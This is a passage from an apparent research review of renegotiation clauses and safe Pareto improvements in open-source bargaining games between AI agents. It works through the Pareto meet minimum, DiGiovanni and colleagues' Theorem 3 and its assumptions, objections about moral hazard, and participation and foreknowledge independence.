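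A transitive rule can still favour one side. For example, a rule that always picks B's favourite fallback is transitive if it breaks ties in favour of the fallback that A prefers. The same is true with A and B swapped.

### Would the sides fight over the rule?

Some selection functions favour A and others favour B, so the two sides could repeat their disagreement when choosing a function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this need not happen. They regard the choice of function as a pure coordination problem, like choosing a programming language for programs that recognise each other's text.

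They argue that players can compensate for any change of function by changing their sets. In the example, A accepts at least a 55 percent chance, B accepts at least a 30 percent chance, and the function that favours B picks 55 percent for A and 45 percent for B. With the same sets, a function that favours A would pick 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B. But B could respond by refusing anything below 45 percent. Only the lottery that gives A 55 percent and B 45 percent would then be left in the agreement set, so the function that favours A would pick it too.

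The general proof works the same way. Let S be the agreement set and sel the original selection function. If both players replace their sets with one that contains only sel(S), every other selection function must pick sel(S) too. The players can therefore reach the same outcomes with any selection function.

DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable for players to expect the same distribution of outcomes whichever selection function they use. To show why this would make agreement easy, they describe a variant of the program game. Each player submits a collection of programs, one for every possible selection function, all with the same default. At the same time, one player, chosen arbitrarily, names a function. The other players then say in turn which function they want. If all the players name the same function, their programs for that function play, and otherwise the defaults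 play. A player who expects to do equally well under every function has no reason to reject the one already named.

### Testing the argument

The proof shows which outcomes are possible under each function, but not that players will adjust their sets in the way needed to reach them. To keep its 45 percent under the function that favours A, B had to know that A would accept 55 percent. If B had held out for 50 percent, the sets would not have overlapped and the nations would have gone to war.

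Suppose B thinks that A is equally likely to insist on at least 55 percent or at least 65 percent, and that the set of lotteries A accepts will not depend on B's set or on the selection function. Under the function that favours B, B can safely accept anything above 30 percent, because the function will choose the best lottery for B that A accepts. B then gets 45 or 35 percent, for an average of 40 percent.

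Under the function that favours A, B gets only the minimum it is willing to accept. If B sets that minimum at 35, it always gets 35. If B sets the minimum at 45, it gets 45 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 22.5. B's best choice with a fixed set is therefore worth 35, so B prefers the function that favours it, by a margin of 5.

Conditional sets can remove this difference. B's program can read A's set and accept only the lottery in it that B likes best. B then averages 40 under either function.

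But A can write a conditional set too. Its program might accept only a 70 percent chance whenever B's set contains a single lottery, in which case the sets no longer overlap. A and B would then be using their sets to bargain over what they might otherwise have bargained over by choosing a function. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept this. They claim that any dispute over functions can be translated into the choice of sets, so the function does not add a second dispute.

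Players are indifferent between functions only if they also expect each other to make this translation. Macé and colleagues explicitly assume that a player expects its counterparts to bargain just as aggressively under one function as under another. They find this plausible because a counterpart that would do badly under some function can choose its sets to prevent that.

The assumption is less plausible if some developers use a standard clause and never revise it. If A always accepts any share of at least 55 percent and B always accepts any share of at least 30 percent, the choice of function determines whether A gets 55 or 70 percent. Both nations then care which function is used, so they face another bargaining problem in choosing it.

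Even players who are indifferent between functions may fail to choose the same one. If each picked at random from ten equally good functions, they would match only 10 percent of the time. In the variant game, the players avoid this by naming functions in turn, so that each can repeat the first player's choice. Nations that have closed their communication lines, as in the Costly War game, cannot do that, so they would need a function that both already expect to use, perhaps because someone has published it as a standard.

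If A and B used different selection functions, both programs would go to line 8 and play their defaults. Algorithm 2 takes the selection function as given, so a program built around a different one does not count as a clause of the same kind. A and B would then fight, even though they both accept every lottery that gives A between 55 and 70 percent. Compared with any of those lotteries, A would lose at least 15 and B at least 30.

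The programs could avoid some of these failures by checking whether their two selection functions pick the same fallback, instead of requiring the functions to be identical. If only one fallback in the agreement set is efficient, every selection function picks it, as in both cases of the first Scheduling Game example, where the players met in Slot 3 or Slot 1. This check would not help A and B if one function picked 55 percent for A and the other picked 70 percent. They could add a rule for settling such differences, but both would then have to use the same rule.

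A shared function is also useless if the sets do not overlap. If A accepts nothing below 70 percent and B accepts nothing below 50 percent, the agreement set is empty and the nations fight. To rule this out, each side would need a fallback that it could add to its set without weakening its position, and the two sides' additions would have to overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that such fallbacks exist and guarantee each side a minimum payoff.

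## The lowest payoff that renegotiation can guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for fallbacks that each side can safely accept, however hard it intends to bargain. They consider the lowest payoff each side could get from a deal that wastes nothing, and prove that, under certain assumptions, both sides can guarantee themselves at least that payoff.

### The worst efficient deal

Let *E* be the set of efficient outcomes. Each player has a least favourite outcome in *E*, and the Pareto meet minimum, or PMM, lists what each player gets in its own least favourite:

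u^PMM = (min over *a* in *E* of u₁(a), min over *a* in *E* of u₂(a)).

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them. Of these, player 1 does worst in Slot 2 and player 2 does worst in Slot 1. Each player's worst payoff is 1, so the PMM is (1, 1), the same payoffs the players get by meeting in Slot 3.

In the Costly War game, every split of the territory is efficient. Aliceland does worst when Bobbesia takes everything, and Bobbesia does worst when Aliceland takes everything, so the PMM is (0, 0). Each nation gets what it would get by conceding the whole territory, but neither gains from the other's concession. They could reach this outcome by leaving the territory empty.

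That is a very modest guarantee, since neither nation gets any of the territory, which is worth 100. But each is still 50 better off than at war. Macé and colleagues apply the idea to mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, annihilation is below the floor for both, and renegotiation that guarantees the floor would avoid it.

The PMM is a floor on average payoffs, so a fallback that meets it can still carry some risk of war. A coin toss between war and an equal split of the territory is worth (−50 + 50)/2 = 0 to each nation, the same as leaving the territory empty. The floor allows less risk of war when war is worse. If war left each nation at −5,000, the chance of war could be at most about 1 percent.

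In some disputes the floor is no better than the conflict itself.

| Game | PMM | Payoffs from disagreement or mutual defection | Gain from reaching the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 each |
| Costly War | 0, 0 | −50, −50 | 50 each |
| Nations A and B, where A is stronger | 0, 0 | 40, 0 | None |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | None |

Nation A would much rather fight than surrender the territory, and B gets 0 either way. The floor therefore doesn't help either of them, and they can still end up at war.

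In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome where one player defects and the other cooperates is efficient, because any change would hurt the defector. Either player could be the cooperator, who gets 0, so renegotiation can guarantee each player only 0, which is less than they get when both defect.

The floor can be lower when more extreme deals are possible. Suppose Bobbesia could also hand over provinces of its own that are worth 200 to either nation. Giving up both the provinces and the disputed territory would be efficient but would leave Bobbesia at −200, so its floor would be lower than its payoff from war. The guarantee is useful to a party only if conflict is worse for it than the efficient deal that is worst for it.

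### What each player adds to its set

The PMM is one pair of payoffs, but a player can safely accept more than that. DiGiovanni and colleagues define player *i*'s Pareto meet projection, or PMP, of an outcome *a* as the set of outcomes *ã* for which:

- uᵢ(ã) ≥ max{uᵢ^PMM, uᵢ(a)};
- uⱼ(ã) = max{uⱼ^PMM, uⱼ(a)}.

The first condition lets player *i* gain as much as the game allows. The second keeps the other player's payoff where it was, or raises it to the floor if it was below that.

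If the players in the Scheduling Game miss each other, their payoffs are (0, 0). Player 1's projection from there contains the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. These form a segment from (1, 1), which is Slot 3, to (3, 1), which is Slot 1. The points in between are lotteries, such as a shared coin toss between Slots 1 and 3, which has expected payoffs (2, 1). Player 2's projection is the segment from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two segments meet only at (1, 1).

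The projection also works when the starting outcome gives one player more than the floor. Suppose the players would otherwise settle on a 50% chance of meeting in Slot 1, worth (1.5, 0.5). Player 1's projection then runs from (1.5, 1) to (3, 1), and player 2's runs from (1.5, 1) to (1.5, 2.5). The projections meet at (1.5, 1), so player 2 rises to the floor and player 1 keeps its 1.5.

In Costly War, Aliceland's projection from war runs from (0, 0) to (100, 0), and Bobbesia's from (0, 0) to (0, 100). Aliceland will accept anything from leaving the territory empty to owning all of it, as long as Bobbesia gets 0.

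DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that actions vary continuously, so that a projection always contains at least one outcome. They consider this assumption harmless because players who share random numbers can use lotteries to fill the gaps between ordinary outcomes.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

A program's PMP-extension is the same program with a larger renegotiation set. Against each counterpart, it calculates the outcome *a* that the original program would reach after any renegotiation, and adds PMPᵢ(a) to the set. Since *a* depends on the counterpart, the set has to be conditional.

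Theorem 3 of DiGiovanni and colleagues starts from any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its PMM payoff. If all the players replace their programs with the PMP-extensions and keep the same beliefs, the result is another subjective equilibrium, and everyone gets at least their PMM payoff. Besides continuous actions and known payoffs, the theorem has three main assumptions:

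1. The selection function is transitive, so adding fallbacks that are at least as good for both players as the old choice leaves neither player worse off.
2. A program with no clause of this kind responds to a counterpart's clause as it would have responded to the default inside it.
3. Each player is certain that extending its own set will not make the counterpart's set less favourable. If the counterpart would have accepted the set Sⱼ, it now accepts Sⱼ ∪ V, where V contains only outcomes from PMPᵢ(a).

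The second assumption simplifies the proof by making a program with no clause behave exactly like one whose clause accepts nothing. The third is a stronger version of the assumption that nobody punishes a clause. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend it by arguing that the added outcomes give the counterpart no new way to gain at player *i*'s expense, but DiGiovanni has since found a flaw in the argument.

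### Why the addition does not hurt the player who makes it

The proof compares player 1's original program with its extension against each program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit. There are three cases:

- Player 2 accepts nothing in player 1's projection. The agreement set stays the same, and so does the outcome.
- Player 2 accepts part of the projection, and the players would have agreed on a fallback anyway. Everything new in the agreement set is at least as good for both players as that fallback. By transitivity, so is the new choice.
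- Player 2 accepts part of the projection, but the players would not have agreed otherwise. The new agreement set contains only outcomes from the projection, which are all at least as good for both players as the default outcome.

The table gives examples from the Scheduling Game. Player 1's original program accepts Slot 1 and the 50 percent chance of Slot 1, and the players' defaults are different slots. The "mixed lottery" is a 25 percent chance of Slot 1 and a 75 percent chance of Slot 3, with expected payoffs of (1.5, 1).

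| Player 2 accepts | Original outcome | Player 1 adds | New outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 2 only | 0, 0 | (1, 1) to (3, 1) | 0, 0 |
| Slots 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | (1, 1) to (3, 1) | 1, 1 |
| The half-chance and the mixed lottery | 1.5, 0.5 | (1.5, 1) to (3, 1) | 1.5, 1 |
| Every outcome | 3, 1 | Nothing new | 3, 1 |

Player 1 does at least as well with the extension as with the original program in every row, so it does not need to know how likely each row is. If the original program was a best response to player 1's beliefs, the extension is too.

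In the first row, the players still fail to meet because only player 1 has extended its set. If player 2 also extends its set, it adds the segment from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Both sets then contain Slot 3, and the players meet there.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove the general result by contradiction. Suppose both players have extended their sets and one still ends up below its floor. Each player's set would contain its projection from that outcome. The two projections share a point that is at least as good for both players and strictly better for the one below the floor, so it would be in the agreement set. But the selection function must pick an efficient member of the agreement set, so it could not have left the players with the worse outcome.

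Each player calculates its projection from the payoffs of the game, and the projections are certain to meet, so the players do not have to agree in advance on Slot 3 or any other compromise. But the projections could fail to meet if the players calculate the payoffs slightly differently. For example, if player 1 puts its own floor at 1.1, its segment starts at (1.1, 1) and no longer touches player 2's.

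Suppose player 1 accepts a wider set, made up of Slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than Slot 1 for either player, as in the earlier example, and player 2 does the same with Slot 2. Their sets then share the whole square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a small error does not prevent an agreement. But player 1 should add the extra outcomes conditionally, so that they do not displace outcomes it prefers.

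Theorem 3 establishes only that each player does at least as well by extending its set, so it does not rule out the original equilibrium, in which some player ends up below the floor. A player who is sure that its counterpart will reject the whole projection gains nothing by adding it. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume, as they did for the clause, that a player who expects the same payoff either way will accept more outcomes. A player who sees some chance that the addition will rescue a failed meeting does not need this tie-break. If player 1 thinks there is a 5 percent chance of the second row in the table, and nothing in the other rows would make it worse off, adding the projection raises its expected payoff by 0.05.

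### Why players stop there

A coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 is worth 2 to each player, twice the floor. Player 1 could add the coin toss to its set, but might then miss a better deal.

Suppose player 1 adds only its projection from (0, 0). Every outcome in the projection gives player 2 a payoff of exactly 1, so player 2 cannot get more by refusing Slot 1 and holding out for another outcome in the projection. If player 1 also adds the coin toss, player 2 gets 2 by refusing Slot 1 and accepting the coin toss. Player 1 then gets 2, when it might have gotten 3 without adding the coin toss.

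Whether this is a good trade depends on player 1's beliefs. Suppose that if player 1 did not offer the coin toss, player 2 would accept Slot 1 with probability *r* and otherwise accept only Slot 3 from player 1's projection. Player 1 would then expect 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*. If player 2 always takes the coin toss when player 1 offers it, offering it is worth 2. Player 1 should therefore offer it if *r* is below one half and leave it out if *r* is above one half.

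A pessimistic player may therefore be willing to go well beyond the floor. But DiGiovanni and colleagues want a guarantee that holds however optimistic the players are, and two optimistic players will each leave out the coin toss.

Macé and colleagues give a similar example in Costly War. Suppose Aliceland is almost certain that Bobbesia's proposed fallback will give Aliceland the whole territory. Aliceland then does best by proposing the same thing, which gives Bobbesia 0. Bobbesia might make this proposal if it expects its own aggressive demand to succeed, and thinks that if the demand fails, Aliceland will probably have proposed to take the whole territory, so that Bobbesia would have to propose the same to avoid war.

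Player 1 could add only the point it likes best in the projection, instead of the whole projection. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 would then add Slot 1 and player 2 would add Slot 2, so their additions would not overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a self-favouring extension and concede that it, too, is at least as good for a player as adding nothing. But a player who adds only Slot 1 gives up a possible meeting with someone who accepts Slot 3 and refuses Slot 1. A player who expects no such counterpart is indifferent between adding only Slot 1 and adding the whole projection, and DiGiovanni and colleagues again rely on its willingness to accept more outcomes when doing so does not make it worse off.

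They add that a player can use both kinds of extension together. The outer program tries for the player's favourite outcome, and its default is an inner program with the full projection. If the attempt fails, the inner program still has the fallbacks that reach the floor.

To secure the guarantee, each player needs to add only the point in its projection that it likes least. In the Scheduling Game, that point is Slot 3 for both players. DiGiovanni and colleagues include the rest of the projection because a player would presumably accept something better for itself.

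### Renegotiating many times

If one round of renegotiation brings the players to (1, 1), more rounds might seem likely to bring them close to an efficient deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate for a fixed number of rounds, *K*, using each round's outcome as the default for the next.

Their Proposition 5 shows that this may barely help. For any *K* and any margin, however small, some beliefs satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3 and lead both players to finish within that margin of the floor, even though successive rounds make both strictly better off. The proposition applies to games with continuous payoffs in which no two players can get their best payoffs at once.

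Suppose the players in the Scheduling Game start from Slot 3 and have ten rounds to improve on it. In each round, each player sets a ceiling on the other's payoff. The ceilings start at 1, and the players must raise them by at least 0.01 per round. The selection function then picks an efficient outcome from those that respect both ceilings.

Player 1 believes that player 2 will probably raise player 1's ceiling by 0.19 per round, so that it is 2.9 at the end. Player 1 sees a small chance that player 2 will raise it to 3. It also believes that its own offers will not affect what player 2 does.

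Player 1 then has no reason to raise player 2's ceiling quickly. If it raises the ceiling by 0.01 per round, it expects to end with about 2.9, leaving about 1.1 for player 2. Raising the ceiling faster would not get player 1 any more, and might lead the selection function to choose an outcome that gives player 1 less.

Player 2 holds the same beliefs with the roles reversed, so it also raises player 1's ceiling by only 0.01 per round. The players move from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01), then to (1.02, 1.02), and finish at (1.1, 1.1). A coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 would have given them 2 each. With a minimum step of 0.001, they would finish at (1.01, 1.01).

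Both players are badly wrong about each other, which a subjective equilibrium allows. Neither can correct the mistake because they submitted all ten rounds of instructions at the start.

A larger minimum step would help. If each player had to raise the other's ceiling by 0.1 per round, ten rounds would take them to (2, 2). But a player who expects 2.9 under the looser rule has reason to oppose the stricter one, under which it might get as little as 2. The players would have to settle this disagreement before using the rule.

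### Earlier work on the same floor

In *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, the economist Matthew Rabin (1994) found a similar floor for two players who know each other's payoffs and can talk before they act. If they talk for long enough and play an equilibrium, each gets at least as much as in the Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium that is worst for it. (DiGiovanni and colleagues date the article to 1991, when Rabin issued it as a working paper.) In the Scheduling Game, it is an efficient Nash equilibrium for both players to name Slot 1 or for both to name Slot 2, so Rabin's floor is also 1 for each player.

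Rabin rejected the hypothesis that communication always leads to an efficient equilibrium. As DiGiovanni and colleagues explain, his guarantee of a payoff floor also requires that players know each other's strategies, apart from any randomisation. The floor can fail under Rabin's second solution concept, in which players can be wrong about each other. That concept is closer to subjective equilibrium, so Theorem 3 establishes the floor in a setting where communication alone does not guarantee it. The theorem assumes that players have binding conditional programs and restricts their beliefs about punishment.

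Rabin's players make their announcements simultaneously. DiGiovanni and colleagues report that Vasco Santos reached analogous results in 2000 for players who take turns.

A different line of work began with agents who disagree about fairness. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents who always cooperate get 12 each, and two who always defect get 8 each. One agent considers (12, 12) fair. The other offers to cooperate in only three rounds, so the first agent would get 9 and the second 14.

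Yudkowsky argues that the first agent should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because otherwise anyone who could read its code would offer it the same poor terms. But if the other agent sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair, the first agent can safely accept something like (10, 11). The other agent then gets less than the 12 it would have got by accepting the first agent's idea of fairness, so it has not profited from claiming a different one. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than in the bargain you consider fair.

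In practice, an agent would prepare a list of acceptable bargains, each worse for both sides than the one before. The first might be (100, 100), followed by (98, 99) and (96, 98). The other agent would do the same from its own starting point, and they would look for a bargain that appears on both lists.

In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule, under which each agent gets what the other considers fair for it. In the example, the first agent gets 11 and the second gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11).

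Armstrong's rule leads to the PMM when both players hold the most extreme views of what is fair. If player 1 in the Scheduling Game thinks Slot 1 is fair and player 2 thinks Slot 2 is fair, each gets a payoff of 1, which is what the other thinks it should get. If either player has a more moderate view, the other does better. Since each player's idea of fairness is an efficient outcome, neither can get less than its worst efficient payoff.

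Yudkowsky replied that this was not the intended proposal, because the other side should lose something with each step away from an agent's idea of fairness. Otherwise, players lose nothing by being greedy. Suppose most players think a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 is fair. Under Armstrong's rule, a player 1 who claims that only Slot 1 is fair still gets 2 against such a player, whose own payoff drops from 2 to 1. If player 1 has any chance of meeting someone who will concede Slot 1, it does better by making the extreme claim. Player 2 has the same incentive, and if both make extreme claims, they get only (1, 1).

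Another commenter pointed out that, under Armstrong's rule, an agent's own payoff does not depend on how much it allots to the other side, so it might choose the allotment that hurts the other side most. The commenter called agents that break ties this way "pirates", and noted that even a tiny penalty of the kind Yudkowsky proposed would give them a reason not to choose that allotment.

The penalty can also hurt both players. If player 1 accepts only Slot 1 or outcomes that give player 2 less than 1, and player 2 does the reverse, any outcome they agree on is below the floor for both. The smaller the penalties, the closer they can get to (1, 1). Macé and colleagues describe Yudkowsky's proposal as a joint procedure that guarantees the PMM if everyone uses it, but that description fits Armstrong's version better. They also note that Yudkowsky did not prove that each agent would choose to take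 part, which Theorem 3 does prove.

The discussion under Yudkowsky's post anticipated renegotiation sets too. In one comment, two agents simultaneously state which bargains they will accept and then receive an efficient point from the overlap. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalised and generalised Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

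Most theories of bargaining start from a disagreement point, which is what the parties get if they fail to agree, and then divide the gains from agreement. Macé and colleagues cite a 2022 solution by Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer, that uses the PMM as the disagreement point.

This choice makes threats less useful. Suppose Aliceland acquires a weapon that would leave Bobbesia at −500 in a war, with Aliceland still at −50. If the nations try to share the gains from avoiding war as equally as possible, Aliceland now gets the entire territory instead of half. But the PMM stays at (0, 0), because the weapon does not change any efficient outcome. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* objects to disagreement points that an opponent would choose only because it knows its target will give in.

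Diffractor also suggests that parties who disagree about fairness could bargain repeatedly, with each success raising what everyone gets if the next round fails. Diffractor expects this to converge quickly on an efficient deal. The players in Proposition 5 raise their fallback in the same way but may make almost no progress, because they need not use the same bargaining solution. Macé and colleagues point out that Diffractor does not address how the parties would agree on a shared bargaining solution.

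## Whether a cheaper fallback invites harder bargaining

People insured against a loss tend to take less care to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard. DiGiovanni raises this as a worry about renegotiation clauses, since an agent that expects collisions to do less harm may choose a more aggressive default. Neither the proof that clauses are safe nor Theorem 3 rules this out, because both assume the players' original programs are fixed.

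### A worked example

The Costly War game, with illustrative numbers, can show how large the effect might be. Suppose Bobbesia's demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and Aliceland knows this. If the two demands are compatible, each nation gets what it asked for, and any unclaimed land stays empty. If they conflict, each nation gets *d*, which is −50 for war, or 0 if both have a clause that leaves the whole territory empty.

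If Aliceland demands *x*, a collision has probability *x*/100, so Aliceland's expected payoff is

*x*(100 − *x*)/100 + *dx*/100.

This is highest when *x* = (100 + *d*)/2. Aliceland therefore demands 25 if a collision means war, and 50 if it means an empty territory.

| Result of a collision | Aliceland's demand | Chance of a collision | Aliceland's average payoff | Bobbesia's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
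| War | 25 | 25% | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Empty territory, same demand | 25 | 25% | 18.8 | 28.1 |
| Empty territory, new demand | 50 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |

If Aliceland kept its old demand, the clause would raise Bobbesia's average payoff from 15.6 to 28.1. But Aliceland does better by doubling its demand, which leaves Bobbesia with 12.5, less than it got when every collision led to war.

The expected loss from collisions does not fall either. Compared with a full division of the territory, the two nations together lose 200 if they go to war and 100 if the territory is left empty, so a 25 percent chance of war and a 50 percent chance of an empty territory both carry an expected loss of 50. The nations' combined payoff rises only because Aliceland's larger demand leaves less land unclaimed when the demands are compatible.

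By the same formula, a fallback worth more than 10 to each nation would make up for the harder bargaining, leaving Bobbesia better off than under the threat of war. If the fallback were a fair lottery for the territory, worth 50 to each nation, Aliceland would demand 75 and the demands would collide three quarters of the time, but Bobbesia would average 40.6. A limited war worth −10 to each nation would leave Bobbesia with 10.6, less than it would get if the fallback were either all-out war or leaving the territory empty.

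In the example, only Aliceland adjusts its demand. If Bobbesia also became more aggressive, so that its demand was equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100, Aliceland's best demand with the empty-territory fallback would drop back to 25. Harder bargaining by one side can therefore make the other more cautious, though the demands would still be incompatible half the time.

The example also assumes that Aliceland is right about Bobbesia, so the threat of war restrains it by a sensible amount. Suppose instead, as in the original version of the game, that each nation wrongly believes there is an 80 percent chance that the other will give way. Each then demands the whole territory, even when conflicting demands mean war. A clause cannot raise those demands any further, and it leaves both nations with 0 instead of −50. Moral hazard does the most damage when fear of war would otherwise keep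 demands low, so a clause helps most when nations would make high demands anyway.

### An offer that leaves little to lose

A clause might also encourage the other side to bargain harder. Theorem 3 assumes that this will not happen when a player adds its Pareto meet projection, the set of fallbacks that leave the other player no better off than at the floor.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* defends the assumption using two players, Alice and Bob. For any fixed set of fallbacks that Bob accepts, Alice adds nothing that is better for Bob and worse for her than what they would have agreed on anyway. Bob therefore seems to have no reason to respond by accepting less.

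The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this argument assumes Bob's set stays fixed, but it doesn't have to. Whatever Bob's set is, Alice's extended program works out what the two would otherwise have ended up with and offers to raise both of them to the floor. Bob therefore still receives the offer if he narrows his set until no agreement is left.

In the Scheduling Game, suppose player 2 can accept Slot 1 or hold out for Slot 2, and let *q* be the chance that player 1 gives way. Without a fallback, accepting is worth 1 and holding out is worth 3*q*, so player 2 should hold out only if *q* is above one third.

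Now suppose player 1 adds Slot 3 as a fallback for when they would otherwise fail to meet. Holding out is then worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* to player 2, which is more than 1 if there is any chance that player 1 will give way.

If *q* is 20 percent, adding Slot 3 raises the value of holding out from 0.6 to 1.4, so player 2 stops accepting Slot 1. Player 1 would have got 3 from meeting in Slot 1 but now gets 1, whether it gives way or ends up in Slot 3, even though adding Slot 3 was supposed to be harmless.

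Player 2 still has no reason to refuse Slot 1 to reach Slot 3, since both are worth 1 to it. But it can refuse Slot 1 in the hope of getting Slot 2, because if that fails, it still gets 1 from Slot 3.

The gamble still carries some risk if player 2 has a better deal to lose. Suppose player 1 offers a shared coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each player. Player 2 should then hold out for Slot 2 only if *q* is above two thirds without the floor, or above one half with it.

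Finnveden's objection undermines the reason for believing one of Theorem 3's assumptions, but it does not show that the theorem's proof is invalid. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements* originally argued that a counterpart would violate this assumption only by punishing the other player pointlessly. Player 2's refusal raises player 2's expected payoff by 0.4, so it is not pointless.

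The post originally called its assumptions about players' beliefs "mild", but a July 2026 revision changed this to "arguably strong". The conference paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues still calls them mild.

### Withdrawing the offer from harder bargainers

DiGiovanni proposes fixing this by offering the floor only to counterparts that do not bargain harder because of it. In the Scheduling Game, player 1's program could work out which fallbacks player 2 would accept without Slot 3 on offer and compare them with the ones player 2 accepts with it. If player 2 has dropped any, player 1's program withdraws Slot 3.

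Suppose player 2's program accepts Slot 1 from most opponents but refuses it when Slot 3 is available as a fallback. Player 1's program detects the difference and withdraws Slot 3, so player 2 gets only 0.6 by holding out. Player 2 does better to submit a program that accepts Slot 1 whether or not Slot 3 is available.

DiGiovanni wrote in the April 2026 agenda that making the offer conditional seemed to be a straightforward solution, but that someone still had to confirm that it makes sense formally. In a more cautious note added to the earlier post, its author calls this solution promising but is not very confident that it works.

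One difficulty is that the test examines how player 2's program reacts to the offer, not why player 2 chose it. Player 2 could submit a program that refuses Slot 1 from everyone. Its set does not shrink when player 1 offers the floor, so the program passes the test and gets Slot 3, even if player 2 chose it only in anticipation of the offer.

Refusing Slot 1 from everyone can leave player 2 worse off, since some opponents may not offer the floor. If a share *m* of them do, and each opponent gives way with 20 percent probability, refusing is worth 0.6 + 0.8*m* on average. That is better than accepting Slot 1 if *m* is above one half, so on these numbers the conditional offer stops restraining player 2 once most opponents offer the floor.

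### Two tests of whether demands have changed

Agents who expect clauses to encourage higher demands may refuse to take part without some assurance that this has not happened. DiGiovanni's agenda discusses two standards they could apply.

An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands it would have made had its counterpart refused to take part. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known, before setting them, that its counterpart would refuse.

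An agent's demand can be participation-independent without being foreknowledge-independent. In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60 percent of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. The demand is participation-independent because the counterpart's actual choice doesn't affect it. It is not foreknowledge-independent, since the agent asked for the extra 10 percent of the pie only because it thought the counterpart might take part.

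Let pᵢ be the default that agent *i* chose, pᵢᴾ the default it would have chosen if the others had used their programs without clauses, and pᵢᶠ the default it would have chosen if it had believed that they would do so. If adding the clause leaves every agent's demand unchanged, participation independence requires pᵢ = pᵢᴾ, and foreknowledge independence requires pᵢ = pᵢᶠ. DiGiovanni describes both definitions as provisional.

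Agents that submit their programs simultaneously and independently always satisfy participation independence, because no agent's choice can depend on what another actually submits. An agent's choice can still depend on what it expects the other to submit. In the worked example, Aliceland demands 50 because it expects both sides to have clauses, and would demand 25 if it expected war. Aliceland therefore satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

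| Situation | Aliceland's demand | Result of a collision | Bobbesia's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses do not exist | 25 | War | 15.6 |
| Aliceland expects a clause, but Bobbesia has none | 50 | War | −12.5 |
| Aliceland expects a clause, and Bobbesia has one | 50 | Empty territory | 12.5 |
| Both have clauses, and Aliceland is foreknowledge-independent | 25 | Empty territory | 28.1 |

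Once Aliceland has settled on 50, Bobbesia gains 25 by having a clause. This is the argument for using participation independence as a standard, which requires that an agent that takes part be in no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. DiGiovanni says that in the simultaneous setting, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make each agent prefer to take part. But Bobbesia would have been better off if clauses had never existed.

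DiGiovanni finds the precise argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, but notes that some researchers consider the property important. One advantage is that it helps when a counterpart never adopts a clause. If Aliceland raises its demand because it expects a clause, but Bobbesia has none, the chance of war doubles to 50 percent and Aliceland's average payoff drops from 6.3 to 0. A developer that gave its AI a clause to prevent conflict could therefore cause more of it. Foreknowledge independence avoids this by keeping the demand at 25.

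Participation independence is harder to satisfy when one side moves first. Suppose Aliceland sees whether Bobbesia has a clause before setting its demand, and demands 50 if Bobbesia has one and 25 if not. Bobbesia then expects 12.5 with a clause and 15.6 without, so it leaves the clause out.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements* mentions unpublished work on cases like this. Under stronger assumptions about beliefs, players have an incentive to use the same default they would use if the others were unwilling to renegotiate. They then renegotiate only with counterparts whose defaults are chosen in the same way.

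Foreknowledge independence could affect the order in which developers make decisions about an AI system. Developers might give the system a surrogate goal so that opponents threaten something the developers do not really care about. If they do this before anyone sets the system's demands, the agent setting the demands will have something to lose from a threat to that goal, and so a reason not to ask for too much. Someone who sets the demands before the surrogate goal is in place has no such reason.

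### Policies chosen with the fallback in mind

The idea of foreknowledge independence draws partly on an objection by the researcher Vojta Kovarik, which DiGiovanni cites. Kovarik argues that safe Pareto improvements work fully as intended only if people choose their policies as though such improvements did not exist.

Kovarik gives the example of bandits who ambush a merchant's caravan. By default, the bandits are armed and the caravan gives in. In the safe version, the bandits come unarmed, and the caravan is supposed to respond as it would to armed bandits.

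| Merchant's orders to the caravan | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whichever order the merchant gives, the safe version is better for both sides, so the bandits adopt it whatever they expect the merchant to do. But the merchant can foresee this and order the caravan to resist, which gives the merchant 9 instead of 4. The bandits then get −1, down from the 3 they got before the safe version was available.

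Readers may not mind if bandits lose out. Kovarik points out that similar payoffs could describe rangers who take a share of the merchant's goods and keep the forest free of monsters. If the rangers can earn 1 by doing something else, they will leave, and the merchant will stop using the road. The merchant then gets 0 and the rangers get 1, instead of 3 each.

This can happen without anyone planning it. If caravans that resist earn more, merchants may copy them without knowing why they do well. A company could likewise come to favour AI negotiators that bargain hard, simply because such negotiators got better results in the past.

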